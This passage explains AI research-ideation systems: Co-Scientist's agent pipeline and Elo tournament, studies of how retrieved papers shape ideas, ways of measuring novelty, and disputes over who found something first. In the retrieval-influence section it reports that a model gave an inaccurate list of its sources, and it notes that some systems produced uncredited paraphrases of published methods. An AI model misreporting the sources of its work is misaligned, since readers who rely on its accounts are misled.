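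Search makes a large difference to these reviews. Gottweis and colleagues gave the Reflection agent ideas that were already published, which should have scored low for novelty. The agent gave them an average of 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it. A model that criticizes its own ideas from memory is therefore likely to overlook earlier work.

The Ranking agent compares hypotheses in a tournament. The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses from the top-ranked ones by filling in missing reasoning, combining several, simplifying one, or deliberately trying something different. The originals stay in the tournament, so a bad revision can't replace a good hypothesis. The Proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, which helps the system remove duplicates and choose which ones to compare.

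The Meta-review agent reads the reviews and debates and summarizes recurring problems. The system adds this summary to the other agents' prompts in the next round, which changes their output without retraining the model. Gottweis and colleagues illustrate this with a search for drugs against ALS, a disease of the nerve cells that control movement. Suppose 90% of reviews mention that a drug may not pass from the blood into the brain. Once this problem is in the summary, every later review should check for it. At the end of the run, the Meta-review agent also writes an overview of the top hypotheses and suggests experiments.

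The scientist can revise the goal during the run or add their own reviews or hypotheses. In a search for leukemia drugs, an expert spent less than an hour writing the initial prompt and about three hours reviewing and selecting from the results. Most of the computation goes to checking hypotheses rather than writing them, according to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026).

However, the checking is far from reliable. Gottweis and colleagues measured how well the system's reviews distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones. The Meta-review agent's feedback raised the AUC from 0.521 to 0.597 on a dataset they had built, but only from 0.629 to 0.634 on a set of graduate-level science questions. Guessing would score 0.5.

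Co-Scientist also relies on open-access papers and has little access to negative results, so it can mistake an unpublished failure for a gap.

### How the tournament works

The Ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs. For the highest-ranked ones, it simulates a debate of several turns about which is more novel, correct and testable, and for the rest it makes a single quick comparison. It tends to pair similar hypotheses, and it gives priority to new and high-ranking ones.

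The results feed into Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

After the match, A's new rating is:

R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

S_A is 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses, and K sets how far one match can move a rating. Every hypothesis in Co-Scientist starts at 1,200.

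Suppose the nap hypothesis, rated 1,200, is matched against the rotating-shift hypothesis, rated 1,400. K is 32, a common value in chess. The nap hypothesis has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^0.5) = 1 / 4.16 = 0.24. If it wins, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.24), or about 24 points. Its rating rises to 1,224, and its opponent's falls to 1,376. If the rotating-shift hypothesis had won instead, it would have gained only about 8 points, because its expected score was already 0.76.

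### What a rising rating shows

Gottweis and colleagues tracked the ratings across 203 research goals, dividing each run into ten equal periods. The best rating and the average of the top ten both tended to be higher in later periods, so more computation produced hypotheses that the Ranking agent rated higher.

A single high rating can be luck. Suppose 32 equally good hypotheses each play five matches against opponents rated 1,200, and coin flips decide the winners. On average, one of the 32 will win all five and finish at about 1,273. But luck should help early hypotheses as much as late ones, so it doesn't explain the steady rise well.

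A better explanation for the rising ratings is that the agents writing the later hypotheses had received a summary of what won and lost in earlier debates. This feedback could have helped them write better hypotheses, or just ones that the Ranking agent tends to pick, and the ratings would rise either way. Since all the agents run on the same family of models, they may also make the same mistakes. If the model had learned something false about sleep, a hypothesis based on it could pass every review and win every match.

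Elo ratings are also relative, so one hypothesis would finish first in a tournament even if all of them were false. A rating of 1,500 in a tournament about nurses can't be compared with 1,500 in one about leukemia. The formula assumes that hypotheses can be ranked from weakest to strongest, which fails if A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

Evidence from outside the tournament modestly supports Co-Scientist. Experts ranked its output against that of three language models from the same period on 11 research goals that the experts had written. Co-Scientist did best, with an average rank of 2.36 (1 is the top). The ranks of four systems always average 2.5, so its lead was narrow. Laboratory tests of a few proposals are stronger evidence because they do not depend on anyone's opinion of the text.

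### How much the retrieved papers matter

Co-Scientist and most of the other systems are built on the assumption that the papers they retrieve shape their ideas. A model may instead draw mainly on what it learned in training, with the papers having little effect. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues tested this in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026), using 45,000 ideas from ten models on 15 machine-learning topics.

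Each model wrote some ideas from the topic alone and others after receiving the titles and abstracts of eight papers. The researchers chose the papers in five ways:

- by similarity to the topic
- by number of citations
- by a mixture of similarity, shared concepts and citation patterns
- by starting from a core paper and adding its references, as ResearchAgent does
- by following chains of citations backward and forward in time

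The researchers drew up ten sets of papers per topic for each method, and each model wrote five ideas from every set. All the papers dated from 2026, so the four 2025 models in the main comparison had probably not been trained on them.

The papers changed how varied the ideas were, which Wang and colleagues measured as the average distance between the ideas' embeddings. Ideas written from the same eight papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less varied than ideas written from the topic alone. When the researchers pooled ideas from different sets of papers, four of the five methods of choosing papers produced 10.2% to 18.1% more variety than the topic alone. The exception was citation chains, whose sets of papers were the most similar to one another. Changing the papers therefore widens the range of ideas more than running the same prompt again.

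The papers had much less effect on the ideas' quality ratings. A model judge gave ideas written without papers an average quality score of 5.83 out of 10, and the five methods averaged between 5.72 and 5.91. Ideas written with papers scored slightly higher for significance and slightly lower for feasibility. The judge's quality scores agreed only weakly with those of three human raters.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the influence of individual papers. They removed one paper from the prompt, left the finished idea unchanged, and recalculated the probabilities that the model gave to each next token in the idea. If removing a paper changes these probabilities a lot, the paper probably influenced that part of the text. They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q with their average M:

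JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

KL measures how far one distribution is from another. For each token, it multiplies the token's probability in the first distribution by the logarithm of that probability divided by the token's probability in the second, then adds up the results. With base-2 logarithms, JS ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Suppose the next word must be "nap" or "rota", and the model gives "nap" a probability of 0.6 with a certain paper in the prompt and 0.1 without it. The JS divergence is then about 0.21. The paper's score for one part of an idea is the average of this divergence over all the tokens in that part.

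Each idea had four parts: a motivation, a core idea, an approach and a plan for validating it. In 79.3% of ideas, one or two of the eight papers had the highest scores for all four parts, and in 39.5% a single paper led every part. If the leading paper for each part were picked at random, one or two papers would lead all four parts in only about 10% of ideas. Some concentration is expected because the parts of an idea belong together, but different ideas also tended to depend on the same paper. When two ideas came from the same eight papers, the same paper led a given part in both about 40% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

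The researchers shuffled the papers, so the first one in the prompt was not necessarily the most relevant, but it still received between 21.7% and 34.5% of the total influence, depending on the model. No other position received more than 16.4%. Longer abstracts also had more influence, while relevance to the topic had no clear effect of its own. If a system always lists its papers in the same order, that order may therefore affect which ideas it generates.

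A reader also cannot rely on the model's own list of its sources. One model proposed a method that closely followed one of its eight papers, which received 82.7% of the influence score for that part of the idea. When asked for its sources, the model listed three other papers. More often the list was roughly right, and the paper with the highest influence score was among the reported sources for 77.6% of the parts.

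These scores show which papers made the text more or less probable, but not necessarily where the idea came from. A model may already know a concept from training, and a paper may only make the model more likely to mention it. The results also come from systems that read eight abstracts once, while Co-Scientist searches repeatedly and reads whole articles. This may spread the influence across more papers, or the first few papers it finds may set the direction for the rest of the process.

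### One goal from papers to ranking

Suppose the psychologist asks Co-Scientist for a hypothesis about why some nurses forget their training after their rota changes, and requires that an ordinary hospital could run the study to test it. The findings and hypotheses in this example are invented, but the steps follow Co-Scientist's design.

| Step | What happens | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The Generation agent finds papers reporting that backward rotas shorten sleep and others reporting that short sleep weakens memory. It summarizes both. | Synthesis |
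| Proposal | It suggests that nurses on backward rotas forget more because they sleep less in the nights after training. | Guess |
| Detail | It adds that the first three nights matter most. | Guess |
| Review | The Reflection agent discards a hypothesis that would require brain scans and another that an older paper has already tested. | Filter |
| Verification | It splits the rota hypothesis into assumptions and looks for evidence on each. | Synthesis where papers address the assumption, a guess where they don't |
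| Tournament | The Ranking agent places the rota hypothesis above one about lighting on the wards. | Filter |
| Evolution | The Evolution agent adds naps and predicts that a short nap after training will remove the difference between rotas. | Guess |
| Overview | The Meta-review agent describes the leading hypotheses and suggests experiments. | Synthesis |

The proposal has the same form as Swanson's argument about fish oil, with backward rotas as A, lost sleep as B and forgetting as C. Both links could be true and the hypothesis still false, for example if nurses lose most of their sleep a week after the training, when the memories are already secure. The detail about the first three nights has even less support, because no paper in the example mentions it. In the finished overview, though, it would probably look as certain as the published findings. The psychologist would need to trace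 each claim to a paper to find out which were guesses.

In the leukemia search, Co-Scientist proposed treating acute myeloid leukemia with KIRA6, a compound that blocks a protein called IRE1α. In its review, the system noted that researchers had already explored this protein as a target in the disease, though not with KIRA6, and rated the hypothesis moderately novel. Here too, the hypothesis combined a published link between the protein and the disease with a guess that this compound would work. Human experts made the final selection, choosing KIRA6 and two other candidates from the system's list for laboratory tests.

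## What makes an idea new

An idea is new only relative to some body of knowledge, so the claim that an idea is new is incomplete until someone names that body. Co-Scientist rated its KIRA6 hypothesis moderately novel, but the same hypothesis would have been entirely new to a first-year medical student and old to a laboratory that had tried KIRA6 the year before without publishing the result.

### New to whom

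Suppose a model proposes that nurses on backward-rotating shifts forget their training because they lose sleep. The idea is new to the model if the model worked it out from other material. It is new to the training data if no training text states it, and new to the published record if no paper, book or public web page states it. It is new to everyone if, in addition, nobody has written it in a notebook or an unfinished dissertation.

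The first two can differ because a model retains only part of its training text. It may work out for itself an idea that was in that text, much as people rediscover things they read and forgot.

An idea can meet one standard of novelty and fail another. Papers appear after a model's training ends, so an idea can be absent from the training data but already published. Training data can also include unpublished material, such as users' conversations with a chatbot. An idea found only in those conversations would be new to the published record but not to the model.

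Most studies of machine-generated ideas judge novelty against the published record, since anyone can search it. Patent law uses a similar standard. Under the European Patent Convention, an invention is new unless someone had already made it available to the public, in any form, before the filing date, so a rival's secret notebook doesn't count. Novelty to everyone is a much harder standard to apply, because no search can rule out that someone had the idea earlier and kept it private.

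### Combining, exploring and transforming

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden drew a related distinction in *The Creative Mind* (1990). An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, working largely alone, rediscovered many theorems that European mathematicians had already proved, so those results were only psychologically creative. Boden thought psychological creativity was the more basic notion for explaining how minds produce ideas, because a person's thinking works the same way whether or not a stranger had the idea first. Historical creativity matters more to a funder choosing studies.

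Boden also distinguished three ways of reaching a new idea. Two of them depend on a conceptual space, her term for a way of thinking with its own rules, such as the rules of chess or the assumptions of a branch of chemistry.

- Combining puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. Swanson did this with fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, and Scideator does it with parts of papers.
- Exploring finds something that the rules of a conceptual space already allowed but that nobody had reached, such as a new chess opening.
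- Transforming changes one of the rules, so that people can think things that were previously impossible. Chemists in the 1850s pictured carbon compounds as open chains, and August Kekulé's proposal that benzene is a ring dropped that assumption.

Whether an idea explores a space or transforms it depends on how one defines the space. Geraint Wiggins argued in 2006 that transforming a space means exploring a larger one, the space of possible sets of rules. On this view, Kekulé was exploring the space of ways that carbon atoms could join, and chains were only one region of that space. So the claim that a model explored a space but did not transform it may partly reflect how the speaker describes the field.

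The three kinds still help in interpreting claims about ideation systems. Krenn and Zeilinger's network of physics concepts can suggest only combinations. A language model can at least write a sentence that denies an assumption or defines a new term, but doing so is easy, and most such sentences are useless. Boden required a creative idea to be surprising and valuable as well as new.

### Three measures and their mistakes

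Nobody can read every paper to check whether an idea is new, so researchers have tried to calculate novelty. One common method compares the idea's embedding with those of earlier papers and looks for the nearest:

novelty = 1 − (highest cosine similarity to any earlier paper)

An idea whose closest paper has a similarity of 0.96 gets a novelty of 0.04. An idea with no paper closer than 0.30 gets 0.70. But a known idea can score highly if it arrives in another field's vocabulary. In 1994 Mary Tai published a method in the journal *Diabetes Care* for finding the area under a curve of blood sugar readings. It divided the area into narrow strips, calculated each one as a simple shape, and added them up. Letters to the journal pointed out that this was the trapezoidal rule, which students learn in introductory calculus. An abstract about glucose and metabolism would probably lie a long way from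 a calculus textbook in any set of embeddings. (The journal's reviewers missed the match too.)

A second approach counts word sequences. A program splits a text into overlapping runs of, say, three words, and calculates the share that appear nowhere in a reference collection. Suppose the collection contains the sentence "Excess acid causes most stomach ulcers", and a program has to score two others:

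| New sentence | Three-word sequences | Share that are new |
|---|---|---|
| "A bacterium causes most stomach ulcers" | 4 | 50% |
| "Too much gastric acid produces the majority of peptic ulcers" | 8 | 100% |

The first sentence is close to Marshall and Warren's idea. The second restates the theory they overturned, and it gets the higher score.

Word sequences are better for detecting copied text. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues used them this way in *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* (2023) and found that models of the GPT-2 generation mostly produced new sentences but sometimes repeated passages of more than 1,000 words from their training text. Long verbatim matches are rarely accidental, so a low novelty score usually indicates copying, but an old idea can still get a high score if its wording is new.

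The third kind of measure ignores the text and looks at the references. Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, took 17.9 million papers and listed every pair of journals that each paper cited. They then shuffled the citations among papers many times to see how often each pair would occur by chance, and scored the pair by how far the real count departed from that:

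z = (observed count − expected count) / standard deviation of the expected count

If two journals would be expected by chance to be cited together 50 times, with a standard deviation of 10, but are cited together only 20 times, then z = −3 and the pair is atypical. Each paper has many pairs, so the researchers used the median z to measure how conventional the paper was overall, and the lowest tenth of its pairs to measure how unusual its oddest combinations were. Papers that were mostly conventional but had some very unusual pairs were the most likely to be highly cited. About 9 in 100 of them reached the top 5% for citations, compared with an average of 5 in 100.

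That result about impact is some evidence that the measure picks out a real quality, but individual papers can still get misleading scores. A mathematician who settles an old problem by a new method may cite only mathematics journals, and the paper would score as conventional. A routine study of nurses' memory would score as unconventional if it cited a journal of violin making for an incidental detail. The measure is harder to apply to machine-generated proposals, because many have no reference list, and Wang and colleagues found that a model's own account of its sources can be wrong.

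All three measures capture differences in form, but novelty as defined earlier concerns substance. A person or an automated judge, such as a prompted model, has to read both texts and decide whether they make the same proposal.

### Old methods under new names

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by language models and asked them to look for existing work that each document resembled. Earlier studies had asked experts how novel a proposal seemed, but an expert who doesn't recognize the source of an idea will tend to rate it as new.

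The experts judged that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) either paraphrased an existing method step for step or borrowed substantially from earlier work. None of these documents credited its source. The researchers contacted the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed the overlap. Most of the other documents resembled published work to some degree, and only a small fraction looked completely new.

One proposal from the Stanford ideation agent, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", was a method for estimating how unsure a language model is about an answer. The method has the model answer the same question several times, measures the similarity between each pair of answers, treats the similarities as a network, and calculates the uncertainty from the network's structure. A 2023 paper by Zhen Lin and colleagues, *Generating with Confidence*, had already proposed this procedure, and "resonance"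 was a new name for it.

The documents had passed the novelty checks built into the systems that wrote them. Gupta and Pruthi also ran controlled tests of automatic detectors on proposals they knew to be plagiarized, and found the detectors inadequate. The "resonance" example suggests why. Commercial plagiarism software looks for matching text, and a paraphrase contains little of it. Detectors that search for related papers take their queries from the proposal, so invented terms make the source harder to find. Even when the search returns the right paper, a model still has to recognize that both documents describe the same steps in different terms.

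The 24% could be too low, since the experts could only report sources they knew or managed to find. It could also be too high, because people told to find resemblances will find some, and researchers have an interest in agreeing that their earlier papers were copied. The figure doesn't show that models copy more than people do, since that would require searching human proposals for copying just as hard. Even so, it shows that a rating of "novel" is weak evidence when the rater wasn't looking for a source.

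"Plagiarism" normally implies that the writer took the idea from somewhere. Readers can't tell from a model's text alone whether it reproduced the 2023 method from training or put the same steps together independently. The difference doesn't affect whether the method is new to the literature, since it had already been published.

### The argument that models only recombine

Some critics think such cases are unavoidable. Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), argue that language models look backward and imitate, while people form theories that go beyond the existing data. In its strictest form, the argument has three premises:

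1. What a language model writes depends only on patterns in its training text.
2. Anything that depends only on such patterns rearranges elements that were already in the text.
3. Rearranging existing elements never produces a new idea.

It would follow that language models can't have new ideas. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

Premise 1 ignores everything that reaches the model from outside its training text. Ideation systems search for recent papers, run code and read experimental results. Developers also train models by rewarding answers that pass automatic checks, which can favor solutions that no person wrote. A defender can reply that this reward only helps a model find sooner what it could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity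 in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Given enough attempts per problem, models without the reward training solved at least as many problems as models with it. But an answer that turns up once in hundreds of attempts is of little use to someone who can't recognize it. Even if the defender is right about the reward, ideation systems still receive new data, so the premise needs at least the words "and whatever information the system receives".

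A pattern can be a general procedure that gives results not found in the examples, which is a problem for premise 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed this on a small scale in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small network on addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 = 7. Its training data contained 30% of the possible sums, and it eventually answered the rest correctly. The researchers analysed its calculations and found that it had learned a method based on sines and cosines. It could not have been rearranging remembered answers, because the answers to the other sums were not in its training data.

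The best reply is that the network stayed inside a space the rule had fixed in advance. Boden would call this exploration, whereas the ideas that matter most in science transform the space itself. Felin and Holweg imagine training a model on everything in print by 1633 and asking it about Galileo's claim that the Earth moves around the Sun. The model would answer that he was wrong, because most of those texts put the Earth at the center.

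This example combines two tasks that were separate in the stomach ulcer case. If asked what is true, the model might well repeat the majority view, as most scholars of the time did. It could still name the moving Earth, which Copernicus had published in 1543, if asked which minority theories deserve work. A harder test would be to train the model on texts from before Copernicus and see whether it proposed the idea. Even then, the idea might not be new to the model, because the ancient Greek astronomer Aristarchus had suggested it and some surviving texts mention him.

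Premise 3 is the weakest. Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis was a new idea made entirely from published findings. If recombination can't be new, a large part of human science isn't new either. AI systems have also found mathematical constructions that nobody had published, and these are new to mathematicians even if they recombine known symbols. Defenders of the premise can answer that people do more than recombine. Warren saw curved bacteria in samples of stomach tissue, which he couldn't have found by rearranging the existing literature. This is a real difference between a scientist and a model that has only read papers, but it is smaller when the model can examine raw data or order an experiment.

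The argument relies on the word "elements", but no single meaning of that word makes both premise 2 and premise 3 secure. If elements are words or symbols, premise 2 is true, but premise 3 is false, because every new theory in print is an arrangement of old words. If elements are whole concepts and methods, premise 3 is more plausible, but premise 2 then needs evidence that a model can never form a concept its training text lacked. The argument also can't settle how often models produce anything beyond near combinations of familiar concepts, which is an empirical question.

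### How bacterial islands spread

A case from 2025 shows how much an idea's novelty depends on what it is compared with. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, usually carry their DNA in a protein shell called a capsid, with a tail that attaches only to certain bacteria. Some bacteria contain stretches of DNA, called phage-inducible chromosomal islands (PICIs), that use phages to spread to other cells. One family, the capsid-forming PICIs (cf-PICIs), makes its own capsids but no tails.

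José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know why nearly identical cf-PICIs occur in different species of bacteria. A phage's tail attaches only to certain bacteria, so an island that relied on one phage should stay within that phage's hosts. The team's experiments showed that the capsids can leave the cell without tails and join tails from phages that infect other species. These tails then deliver the island to a new host.

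Before publishing this finding, the team put the question to Co-Scientist. Penadés, Gottweis and colleagues describe the result in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a mechanism of gene transfer crucial to bacterial evolution* (2025). Its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages to widen their host range, which matched the unpublished finding. Penadés told the BBC that he had emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and that the company said it did not. He also said that the system's four other hypotheses made sense. One of them, he said, was new to his team, which had started working on it.

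But in 2023 Nasser Alqurainy, Penadés and others had published *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature*. *New Scientist* reported in March 2025 that the scientists had given this paper to Co-Scientist with the question. The paper included the fact that the islands take tails from phages, and the question included the fact that they cross between species. The system still had to infer that the tails come from phages of several species. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés told the magazine.

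On this evidence, the hypothesis was probably new to the system and, in its final form, new to the published record. The Imperial team already had it, so it was not new to everyone. When a test uses a privately confirmed result, the system can't be the first to propose it, but researchers can check at once whether its answer is right.

The step from the 2023 paper to the hypothesis was short, though that is easier to see in hindsight. According to *New Scientist*, the team had assumed at the time that an island could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. This assumption kept them from making the connection, even though they had the same information. Co-Scientist may have reached the answer because it overlooked this supposed limit, which would help here but do harm wherever the limit is real. The contrast between two days of computing and years of research is also less striking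 than it sounds, because much of the human work was experiments to establish that the hypothesis was true.

The scientists had also done the work that Swanson's method leaves to the searcher. They had chosen a puzzle with an answer and supplied the paper that contained most of that answer.

### The repeating DNA pattern

In the cf-PICI case, the people who had the earlier result had set the test themselves. In September 2026, the person who had the earlier result learned of the machine's version from a press announcement.

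In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the AI company Anthropic announced that its model had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company's scientists ran copies of Claude as agents, programs that carry out a long task with little supervision. The technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a survey of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. The agents looked for anything unusual around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

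According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, collected more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. One of those 20 systems had a partner gene and a long row of repeats beside the enzyme, each repeat about 200 DNA letters long. CRISPR, the bacterial system behind the best-known method of gene editing, also has a row of repeats, which biologists first noticed as an odd pattern in DNA. Other scientists had already identified the enzyme in the new system. Anthropic's claim was about the repeats and the partner gene.

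Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had made the discovery first. They had studied the same enzymes for four years and called them "jumbotrons", but had not published their findings. "We were aware of these repeats more than one year ago," Mestre told The New York Times, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). He told CNN that the two findings were essentially the same.

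Recul had also used Claude for his research, and reported that drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems were on his private account. He raised the possibility that Anthropic had trained later models on this material, but said he could not demonstrate it. He did not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work, and thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests.

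In a statement that Bot Mutiny quotes, Anthropic replied that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system", its name for the enzyme and its repeats. The company added that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biologists have no access to them.

These statements are largely compatible. Anthropic judges novelty against the published record, and nobody in these accounts has produced an earlier paper that describes the repeats. Mestre judges it against what anyone knew, including people who haven't published. If his account is right, the pattern was already known in Copenhagen but hadn't been published. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times that "many of us know about these systems", which could mean the repeats or only the previously published enzymes.

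The two sides disagree about whether the pattern was new to the model. Yoon and colleagues report that the agents' session transcripts show Claude finding the repeats by reading the DNA sequences directly, and they trace this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Claude could therefore plausibly have found the pattern without Mestre's account, since the repeats are in the database. The transcripts can't rule out that something in the training data made the model more inclined to look there, but no evidence points to that either. A more direct test would be for outsiders to search the training data for distinctive phrases from the dissertation drafts. Outsiders have also had no chance to compare the drafts with Anthropic's results, so Mestre's claim to priority is as hard to check as the company's denial.

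Human direction affects who deserves credit, but not whether the pattern is new. Yoon and colleagues state that the scientists chose reverse transcriptases as the place to search. In a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes, the technical report describes the search itself as running "without human intervention" and says the authors directed the later analysis, with Claude writing and running the code. The agents therefore picked the anomaly themselves within a promising area that people had chosen, which is more than Co-Scientist had to do with the cf-PICIs, where it was given the puzzle.

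Some biologists cared less about who found the system first than about how much had been discovered. According to one widely shared post, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes from MIT Technology Review, finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and discovery means working out what it does. Laboratory tests by Anthropic's scientists showed that the system's repeats are copied into separate short RNA molecules when a virus infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. Nobody yet knows what the system is for, or whether it can edit genes.

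In Peirce's terms, the agents found a surprising fact, and the hypothesis that would make it unsurprising is still at an early stage. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the RNA molecules direct the enzyme, which can be tested regardless of who first saw the repeats.

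## How experts rate machine-generated ideas

Most machine-generated ideas are never tested in a laboratory, so researchers usually judge their quality by asking experts to read and score the proposals.

An expert's score for an untested idea mixes several things. Suppose one sleep researcher gives the nap proposal 7 out of 10 and another gives it 4. The first may be a lenient marker, may have a soft spot for naps, or may have read it after five dull proposals. A simple model writes each score as a sum:

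score = quality of the idea + rater's leniency + rater's taste for such ideas + chance

Averaging over many raters shrinks the last three terms, but only if the raters' tastes differ. If every sleep researcher overrates studies of naps, their average rating for those studies will also be too high. A "quality" rating combines novelty, feasibility and other criteria, and each rater decides how much weight to give each one.

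### Researchers against an ideation agent

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, ran the first large blind comparison between ideas from experts and ideas from a language model. They recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, most of them PhD students, and gave each ten days to write one idea. Each researcher received $300, and the five with the best scores each received another $1,000. Then 79 reviewers, 24 of whom had also written an idea, scored the experts' and the model's proposals.

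Every idea concerned prompting, which means getting better answers from a language model by changing its input. Such projects are cheap to carry out. The writers chose among seven topics: bias, coding, safety, multilingual models, factual accuracy, mathematics and uncertainty. The team matched each human idea with a machine idea on the same topic, so a preference for certain topics could not decide the result.

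The machine ideas came from a fairly simple agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024. It worked in four steps:

1. The model searches for up to 120 papers on a topic and ranks them by relevance, by whether they report experiments, and by how likely they are to inspire new projects.
2. It writes 4,000 short candidate ideas. Each prompt includes ten of the top-ranked papers, chosen at random, and the titles of the ideas so far, with an instruction not to repeat them.
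3. A program discards any candidate whose embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with an earlier one.
4. The model compares the survivors in pairs over five rounds. A proposal earns a point for each win and next meets one with a similar total, as in a Swiss chess tournament.

Only about 5% of the candidates, or 200 per topic, remained after the third step. The share of new ideas kept falling as the model generated more, so generating another 4,000 candidates would have added few new ones. The team had tested the model for the fourth step on pairs of conference submissions, and it identified the accepted paper 71.4% of the time.

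Si picked a third set of 49 ideas by hand from the same pool. Only 17 of them had also been selected through the tournament.

Because people and models write differently, the proposals had to be made uniform to keep reviewers blind to their source. All of them followed the same template, and a language model then rewrote them in one style. Si checked that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the human and model proposals apart were right half the time, which is no better than guessing.

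The reviewers scored each idea from 1 to 10:

| Quality | Human ideas | Machine ideas | Machine ideas picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Machine ideas scored higher on novelty on average, and the difference was statistically significant whether the team treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The machine and human scores still overlapped a lot. If the ideas' scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen machine idea would score higher than a randomly chosen human one about two times in three.

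The feasibility gap was not significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real difference. Machine ideas scored 0.27 points lower, with a margin of error of about 0.5 points, so they could have been anywhere from 0.8 points less feasible to 0.2 points more.

### Explaining the lead on novelty

The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. In a survey afterward, 37 of the 49 writers said they had come up with their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The agent's entries were the ones it ranked highest among about 200 candidates per topic. The study therefore compared researchers' ordinary ideas with the agent's top picks. That comparison is fair for someone who needs an idea next week and could ask either, but it is less informative about the ideas researchers choose to spend a year on.

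Another difficulty is that the reviewers were not required to search for earlier work. Of the 298 reviews, 80 linked to existing papers to argue that an idea was not new, and the rest relied mainly on what the reviewer already knew. "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", the proposal whose procedure had already appeared in a 2023 paper, received an average overall score of 6 in Si and colleagues' study, higher than the mean for any of the three groups.

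The reviewers' overall scores also correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but only weakly with feasibility (0.10). An idea could therefore score well overall while being very hard to carry out. One machine proposal called for retraining BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, with only the time and hardware available to a student. Others didn't explain how a step would work, which may have raised their novelty scores, since a reader can't match an unclear method to a known one. A reviewer wrote of another idea, "I don't think this will be a groundbreaking finding, but it will probably work," which Si and colleagues quote as typical of the human proposals.

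In a follow-up, the team tested whether the more exciting ideas would work by having researchers carry out ideas from both groups.

### Researchers with a model's help

Most scientists can use a model to improve their own ideas. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this in eye medicine in *Can large language models help young researchers develop new clinical research ideas?*, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They compared three researchers alone, three models alone (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2), and researchers who first wrote their own ideas and then improved them with a model of their choice. Each group produced ideas on a given topic, after reading a paper, and in a group discussion.

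Fifteen ophthalmologists scored the ideas without knowing their source. Ideas from researchers alone averaged 5.7 out of 10, those from models alone 5.9, and those from researchers assisted by a model 6.7. The gap between the first two could easily be due to chance, as could the gap in overall scores at Stanford. The assisted researchers' lead was significant except in the group discussions, where researchers' ideas scored 6.6 with or without a model.

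The ophthalmologists also guessed where each idea came from. Yang and colleagues measured their success with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses:

kappa = (share correct − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

Kappa was 0.09, which means about 39% of the guesses were right, compared with the 33% expected by chance with three groups of equal size. Dislike of machines therefore had little opportunity to affect the scores.

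The study does not show that the models caused the improvement, because the assisted researchers worked on their ideas twice and no group revised its ideas without a model. Only three people wrote alone, so one strong or weak researcher could also have changed that group's average a lot.

### How far reviewers agree

Si and colleagues measured reviewer agreement by randomly splitting each idea's reviewers into two halves. They used one half's scores to pick the top and bottom quarter of the ideas, then checked whether the other half agreed on which were high and which were low. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the same measure, reviewers of finished papers reached 66.0% at NeurIPS in 2021 and 71.9% at ICLR in 2024, two large machine-learning conferences. Finished papers include results, which give reviewers more to agree on.

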